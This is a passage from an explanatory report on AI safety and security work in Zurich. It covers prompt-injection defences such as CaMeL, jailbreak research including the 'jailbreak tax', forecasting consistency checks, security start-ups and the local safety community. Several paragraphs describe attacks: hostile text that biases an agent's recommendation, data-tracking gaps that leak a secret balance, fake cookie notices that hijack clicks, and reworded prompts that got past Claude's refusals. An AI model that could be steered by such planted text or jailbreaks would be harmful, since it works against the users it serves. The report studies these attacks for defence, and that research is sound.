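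Some of the difficulty arises because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that someone must therefore document in advance what every tool returns. That only has to be done once, but it's harder to see how to handle a request such as "do whatever Bob asks in his email", because the steps are in the untrusted text.

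CaMeL also leaves several kinds of attack open. For example, if a user wants a hotel recommendation, a dishonest hotel can still plant text that makes the quarantined model prefer it, without any forbidden action taking place. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start approving everything.

CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an agent must keep a customer's bank balance secret. Its program first records that the customer is rich, then cancels the record only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the record as secret only if the program changes it, so when the balance is high, the record stays unmarked and the agent can send it to anyone. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, which was not designed for strict guarantees about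 where information goes. Garby and colleagues instead built their own small language and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps. On the banking tasks, attacks on their agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policies.

The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because a planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), including Tramèr, had the planner write long programs with many branches, averaging 41 tool calls compared with about 5 for AgentDojo. Their agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models without the protection. An attacker couldn't add new steps to the plan, but could influence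 which of the existing branches the agent took. For example, an agent that planned to dismiss cookie notices would click on an advertisement that imitated one and land on the attacker's website. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click might do almost anything.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. Their system examines the whole plan before the agent starts. For example, if a company requires an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, the system can reject a plan that has no approval step and have the model write another.

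### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Success rates can also mislead in jailbreak research, because researchers often count a jailbreak as successful if the model stops refusing, even if its answer is useless. When the models that Carlini and colleagues attacked in 2023 gave poor advice on getting away with murder, it was hard to tell whether the models could not have given better advice or the attack had made their answers worse.

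It takes an expert to judge instructions for a bomb, and even an expert can't say how well the model would have answered without its alignment training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They told some models not to answer questions about mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse them. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

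tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The calculation includes only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A jailbreak called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target model complies, had a tax of about 91 per cent on these problems, leaving an accuracy of 8 or 9 per cent. The highest tax measured for any attack was 92 per cent.

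Other attacks largely preserved the model's accuracy, including retraining it to answer again and filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. The training to refuse had therefore not erased the model's knowledge, and the attacks themselves caused the larger drops in accuracy. A high success rate didn't predict a small loss of accuracy, and larger models did no better than small ones.

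To test the safeguards of a real product, the researchers rewrote arithmetic problems to seem dangerous, as in "1 bomb + 1 bomb". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of them. Two jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of its answers fell by up to 26 per cent. To make sure that the strange wording didn't cause the drop, the researchers kept only problems that Claude could solve with "unicorn" in place of "bomb".

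The results give some support to the view that not every jailbreak is dangerous. But the jailbreak tax is not reliable protection, because attackers can choose the working method that reduces performance least, and anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it. Multiple-choice biology and school mathematics are imperfect stand-ins for building a weapon. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to models without alignment training, so that researchers can measure the loss on dangerous tasks directly.

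### Checking forecasts before the answer is known

Another project from Tramèr's group dealt with questions whose answers nobody knows yet. People may want to rely on a model's judgement about events years away, before anyone can check it against what happens. The project is closer to AI safety than to security because it involves no attacker.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, looked for contradictions instead. Suppose that before an election a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 per cent chance of winning. At most one of them can win, so at least one number is too high, and we know this before anyone votes. If the model bet at its own odds, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Republicans. A trader could sell it both for $1.20 and never have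 to pay out more than $1. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in this way, but they use a more elaborate market, in which the profit here would be about 4 cents.

They applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasts about events in 2024 and compared the results with each model's accuracy once the outcomes were known. The most informative check used conditional probabilities. For example, the chance that a candidate wins the nomination, multiplied by the chance that the candidate wins the election if nominated, should equal the chance that both happen. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Some other checks were nearly useless. On the news questions, inconsistency between forecasts for an event and its opposite had a slightly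 negative correlation with forecasting error.

Better models are both more consistent and more accurate, which probably explains part of the link between consistency and accuracy. A model can also be consistent and wrong. One that answers 50 per cent to every question passes several of the checks, and when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. A contradiction proves that a model has made an error, but training it to avoid contradictions might just make its errors harder to find. The group also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, which will eventually show whether the method works over longer periods.

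### Three companies

Of the businesses that grew out of this research, Invariant Labs, which spun off from ETH in 2024, had the closest connection to the work on agents. It was led by Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner, Vechev and Tramèr, according to Snyk, the software security company that later bought it. Fischer and Beurer-Kellner also co-authored AgentDojo. Invariant Labs ran a public collection of benchmark results where developers could see what an agent had done at each step. Its main product, Guardrails, was a layer of security rules that developers could add to an existing agent, according to Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported that Snyk announced the purchase on 24 June 2025 for an undisclosed price.

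Lakera was a Zurich company but not an ETH spin-off. Its founders, including the chief executive David Haber, were AI specialists from Google and Meta, according to Check Point, the Israeli security company that agreed in September 2025 to buy it. Lakera sold software that protects language models and agents while they are running. It was best known to the public for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, with stronger defences at each level. The game gave Lakera a large supply of attacks invented by people, which is useful because people still find weaknesses that automated methods miss. The companies didn't disclose the price, but Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives an estimate of $300 million. Check Point said it would build its global AI security centre around Lakera's Zurich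 headquarters.

LatticeFlow works mainly on testing and compliance. It spun out of ETH, according to Data Phoenix's *COMPL-AI is the first evaluation framework for the EU AI Act*, and its chief executive, Petar Tsankov, co-founded it. Its products help companies assess AI models and connect business risks to technical checks. In October 2024 it launched COMPL-AI with ETH and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that Vechev founded. The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for AI systems, such as security and fairness, but does not specify exactly how to measure them. COMPL-AI translates the Act's requirements into technical ones and uses 27 existing benchmarks to test language models against them.

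LatticeFlow AI (2024) reported that in the first round many models scored only about 50 per cent on the cybersecurity and fairness benchmarks, while most did well at avoiding harmful and toxic text. The company acknowledged that copyright and privacy were still hard to test. A European Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI as a "first step" in turning the AI Act into technical requirements. It remains an unofficial test, as *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* notes, so a good score doesn't show that a model complies with the law.

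## 2022–2026: from a reading group and one large employer to a conference and new company offices

ETH's start-ups sold protection against attackers. People in Zurich who worried mainly about advanced AI itself organised separately, with little money and almost entirely as volunteers. Meanwhile, the American companies building that AI began to open offices in the city, much smaller than Google's.

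### From reading group to association

ZAIA began as a reading group on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. From 2022 it added talks, social events and an introductory course, and it later renamed itself Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS). By early 2026 it had a team of seven volunteers, who ran a talk series called AI Futures and organised coworking days for members at PEAKS, a shared office in the city. Members could get individual career advice from EA Switzerland, the local branch of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

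Fifty-three people came to one *AI Safety Intro Evening* in ETH's main building. Over an hour and a half, students introduced current problems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and discussed how worried one ought to be. They also presented their six-week course, the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme. Participants in such courses usually read a few papers or essays each week and discuss them in a small group with someone who knows the field. Typical subjects are how developers train models, why a model might learn the wrong aim, and how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

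Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* is more demanding. Its organisers recommend some experience of machine learning and the background that the course provides, because the discussions assume that everyone knows the main terms. Twelve people attended a session on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers can tell a model to favour owls and then have it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers will name owls as its favourite animal more often, provided both models started out the same. If the trait were dangerous, a developer could read all the numbers and see nothing wrong. The group also discussed Isaia Gisler's unfinished research on whether the effect occurs in ordinary language.

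The numbers were small for a city with so many AI researchers.

### The Zurich AI Safety Day

ZAIS and BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety courses, held the community's first large event, the Zurich AI Safety Day, at ETH on 27 September 2025. More than 350 people applied and more than 200 attended. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that supports much of the field, funded the event, but the organisers learned they would get the money only a month beforehand. They managed partly because their recognised student organisation at ETH could book rooms in advance, mostly for free.

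BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day* lasted ten hours and included 14 talks and workshops. BlueDot advertised separate tracks on technical research and governance. The technical track covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) and methods of supervising very capable systems, while the governance track covered controls on computing power and international policy. The event was also a job fair. More than 20 organisations had stands over lunch, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Palisade Research, and BlueDot had promised that the exhibitors would be hiring.

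The organisers called it an AI safety event rather than an effective altruism one because they hoped to attract people who already worked in AI. They wanted about 40 per cent of participants to be new to AI safety, and 36.5 per cent were. They also invited journalists and politicians to discuss the risks of AI, but none took part.

Respondents to the organisers' survey rated the day 4.63 out of 5 on average, and 80 per cent said they had decided on concrete next steps. But only 85 people replied, 34 per cent of the roughly 250 asked, and satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply. If nobody else decided on next steps, the true share would be about 27 per cent (68 of 250). That would still be a good result for a one-day event, although deciding on a next step is much easier than changing careers. When asked what had been most valuable, 67 per cent of respondents chose one-to-one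 conversations and 50 per cent chose the fair.

A local performance art group also gave the day a prize for the best of more than 230 events in Swiss AI Weeks, a national programme. The prize brought ZAIS some publicity and a connection with the artists, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the research.

### Looking for a paid director

In early 2026 ZAIS advertised for its first director, a full-time post funded for 14 months from May, with a salary of 75,000 francs a year. The director would advise students and experienced engineers on moving into AI safety, run the volunteer programme and raise money for the period after the first grant. ZAIS also wanted to help prepare for the international AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

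One of the director's tasks was to identify ETH professors and doctoral students whose work was relevant to AI safety and to interest them in working together. Until then, ETH had mostly supplied ZAIS with rooms and students. Tramèr's group had been doing relevant work a short walk away for four years. Some ZAIS members may well have known its researchers, but the advertisement suggests that ZAIS didn't yet have regular links with the university's laboratories.

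ZAIS scheduled a community retreat at a youth hostel on Lake Zurich for July 2026. That month, *Save the date* (Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann, 2026) announced a larger successor to the conference, the Swiss AI Safety Days, planned for 7 and 8 November at ETH. The organisers aimed for more than 300 participants and more than 30 organisations. They had given themselves more time and staff than in 2025, when late preparation had caused several problems.

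### OpenAI hires a team and loses it

In December 2024 OpenAI announced an office in Zurich and hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind to set it up. The three specialised in multimodal models, which handle pictures and sound as well as text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*, the new unit would start with multimodal research, which OpenAI considered essential to its goal of building AGI. heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* noted that Zurich was unusual because the company's other European offices did less to develop new technology.

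The three researchers left in June 2025, after less than seven months, to join a team at Meta that was trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Loizos (2025), in *Meta's recruiting blitz claims three OpenAI researchers*, attributed the news to the Wall Street Journal. OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers* reported that OpenAI had confirmed their departure and that Meta had offered some researchers $100 million to join the team.

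According to Greater Zurich Area, Meta had had an office in Zurich since 2017 and worked there on privacy engineering and cryptography. This work is closer to security than the multimodal research for which OpenAI had hired the three, though protecting users' data is different from making a language model safe.

OpenAI's Zurich office stayed open after the people who founded it left. In October 2026 the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche still listed the company among those with a branch in the city. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised for a *Forward Deployed Engineer* in Zurich to help large customers use its models by finding out what they needed, then designing and building the systems. This job is very different from the research that OpenAI announced in 2024, though we can't infer from one advertisement what everyone else in the office does.

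### Anthropic's office

Anthropic named Neil Houlsby head of its own Zurich office in February 2025. He had spent ten years at Google DeepMind, according to Davies in *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*. Houlsby and OpenAI's three recruits had all worked on the Vision Transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. So both companies built their Zurich offices around people Google had brought together there.

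Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, and some descriptions of the office reflect this. In the announcement, which Greater Zurich Area published, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that Houlsby's team would work on "core technical challenges in safe, and responsible ML and AI". That description is broad, but *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, an Anthropic advertisement for jobs in Zurich, is more specific. The team works on pretraining and concentrates on multimodal models. Sample projects include speeding up attention, comparing variants of the transformer, preparing large datasets and spreading a training run over thousands of chips.

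In the advertisement, Anthropic asks for people with ambitious goals for AI safety, and one of the sample projects, making interactive pictures of what happens inside a model, is close to interpretability. But most of the work would make models more capable. Anthropic argues that research has the greatest impact when a company works as one team on a few large projects, and someone who accepts this might count pretraining in Zurich as a contribution to safety. If safety research is defined more narrowly, as work that sets out to find or reduce the dangers of a model, neither Anthropic's advertisement nor OpenAI's announcement describes a Zurich team with that purpose.

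The choice of multimodal research is also relevant to security. Carlini, Tramèr and their colleagues tested image-based attacks in 2023, so a team teaching models to understand images is working on a feature with a known security problem. Those tests don't establish how vulnerable later models are.

### How large is the "hub"?

After OpenAI's announcement, the promotion agency Greater Zurich Area wrote that Anthropic's Zurich office would be a hub for its European operations and research. The agency's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich* called the city one of Anthropic's "key European hubs".

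When Anthropic announced more than 100 new European jobs in 2025, it said they would be mainly in Dublin and London, and referred to "a small research-focused office in Zurich". In a later announcement, it again distinguished the new jobs in Dublin and London from its "research-focused" Zurich office. Its European operations were clearly based elsewhere, although a small office can still do important research.

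In November 2026, days after Anthropic's record stock market flotation, Tages-Anzeiger reported that the company had rented about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, Zurich's former main post office. The space has room for about 150 desks, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026). About 20 people on LinkedIn said they worked on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and roughly half of them had joined in the previous six months. If Anthropic filled every desk, it would have more than seven times as many people in the city, but still only about 3 per cent as many as Google.

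The report of the lease relies on unnamed sources. The property firm Colliers had announced that an unnamed international technology company was taking a space of the same size. Anthropic declined to comment, and the number of people it plans to employ there is not publicly known, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025), which the magazine updated after the report. The owner is renovating the building and expects it to be ready in the first half of 2027. The newspaper estimated the rent at about 2 million francs a year by multiplying the floor area by 800 francs, the advertised price for smaller spaces in the same building.

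Anthropic was also looking for customers in Switzerland by then. Bilanz's *So will Anthropic die Schweiz erobern* (2026) described a Zurich event on 1 June about the company's programming tool, Claude Code, attended by researchers, founders, lawyers and technology chiefs. New desks might therefore go to sales staff or engineers who help customers, as well as to researchers.

### Where the community and the companies meet

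People move between ETH and these companies, but it's hard to say how many come from safety or security research. Greater Zurich Area says that ETH graduates join Anthropic but doesn't name any. The clearest case is Javier Rando's move from the SPY Lab to Anthropic. His move doesn't mean Anthropic does its security research in Zurich, since a researcher from Zurich can work in another of its offices.

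Kaplan is scheduled to speak publicly at ETH Zurich on 10 December 2026 with Ana Klimovic, an ETH professor, about the future of advanced models and the relationship between industry, academia and society (ETH Zurich, *Global Lecture Series*, 2026).

Apollo Research, a London-based company that works mainly on safety, has a less visible presence in Zurich. It tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims. According to the advertisement for the director, Apollo uses the same shared office as ZAIS. This is a modest presence, and it doesn't show how much of Apollo's research happens in the city.

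ZAIS treats the big companies mainly as a source of recruits. Its new director was to approach experienced staff at Google, IBM and Microsoft and help them move into safety work. The difference in pay makes this difficult, especially for engineers with families and Zurich rents. *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers up to 680,000 francs a year in Zurich. That is about nine times what ZAIS offered its director, though it compares the top of one company's range with the salary at a small association, so it exaggerates the typical gap.

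### The dispute over talent

Many people in Switzerland worry more about who employs the country's AI researchers than about AI risk. ETH and its sister university in Lausanne, EPFL, train many of these researchers, and American companies hire some of the best. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) reports that the newspaper NZZ calls this a brain drain. Andreas Krause, chairman of the ETH AI Center, told NZZ that a large share of the centre's graduates go to big technology companies. Critics fear that Switzerland will have too few people to build its own AI and will depend on foreign suppliers.

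Companies begin recruiting long before students graduate, by funding research at ETH, offering internships and providing mentors. In 2026 Google gave the ETH AI Center 500,000 francs, and three doctoral students received money and mentoring from the company. Google also finds recruits through a student club that runs programming competitions. Universities usually welcome this support, so it is awkward for them to complain when graduates leave for these companies. There are no exact figures on how many leave, so Krause's impression is the best evidence available. Krause is well placed to know, but the impression covers only one centre.

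Greater Zurich Area replies that talent "rarely leaves the ecosystem", because people move between the American companies' Zurich offices, the universities and start-ups. Its best evidence is that former employees of Google in Switzerland have founded about 210 companies in two decades and created around 2,600 jobs, or about 12 per company. The total is roughly half the number of people Google employs in Zurich. These jobs are a real benefit, but the figures don't show how many of the founders would have started companies anyway. The agency also has an obvious interest in this view, because its purpose is to attract foreign companies.

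Both sides can be right because they are counting different things. Someone who goes from ETH to Google's Zurich office stays in the city, pays Swiss taxes and may later found a company there, but meanwhile builds products for an American company that decides what to work on and owns the results. In 2024 and 2025, for example, Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai worked for Google, OpenAI and Meta in turn, and for no Swiss employer.

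The safety community has a similar problem. Someone in Zurich who wants to work full time on the risks of advanced AI may well be better off leaving. The organisations at the community's 2025 fair included the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, both based in London, and FAR.AI and Palisade Research, both based in Berkeley, California. ZAIS also planned to direct people to training programmes such as MATS, which runs mainly in Berkeley and London.
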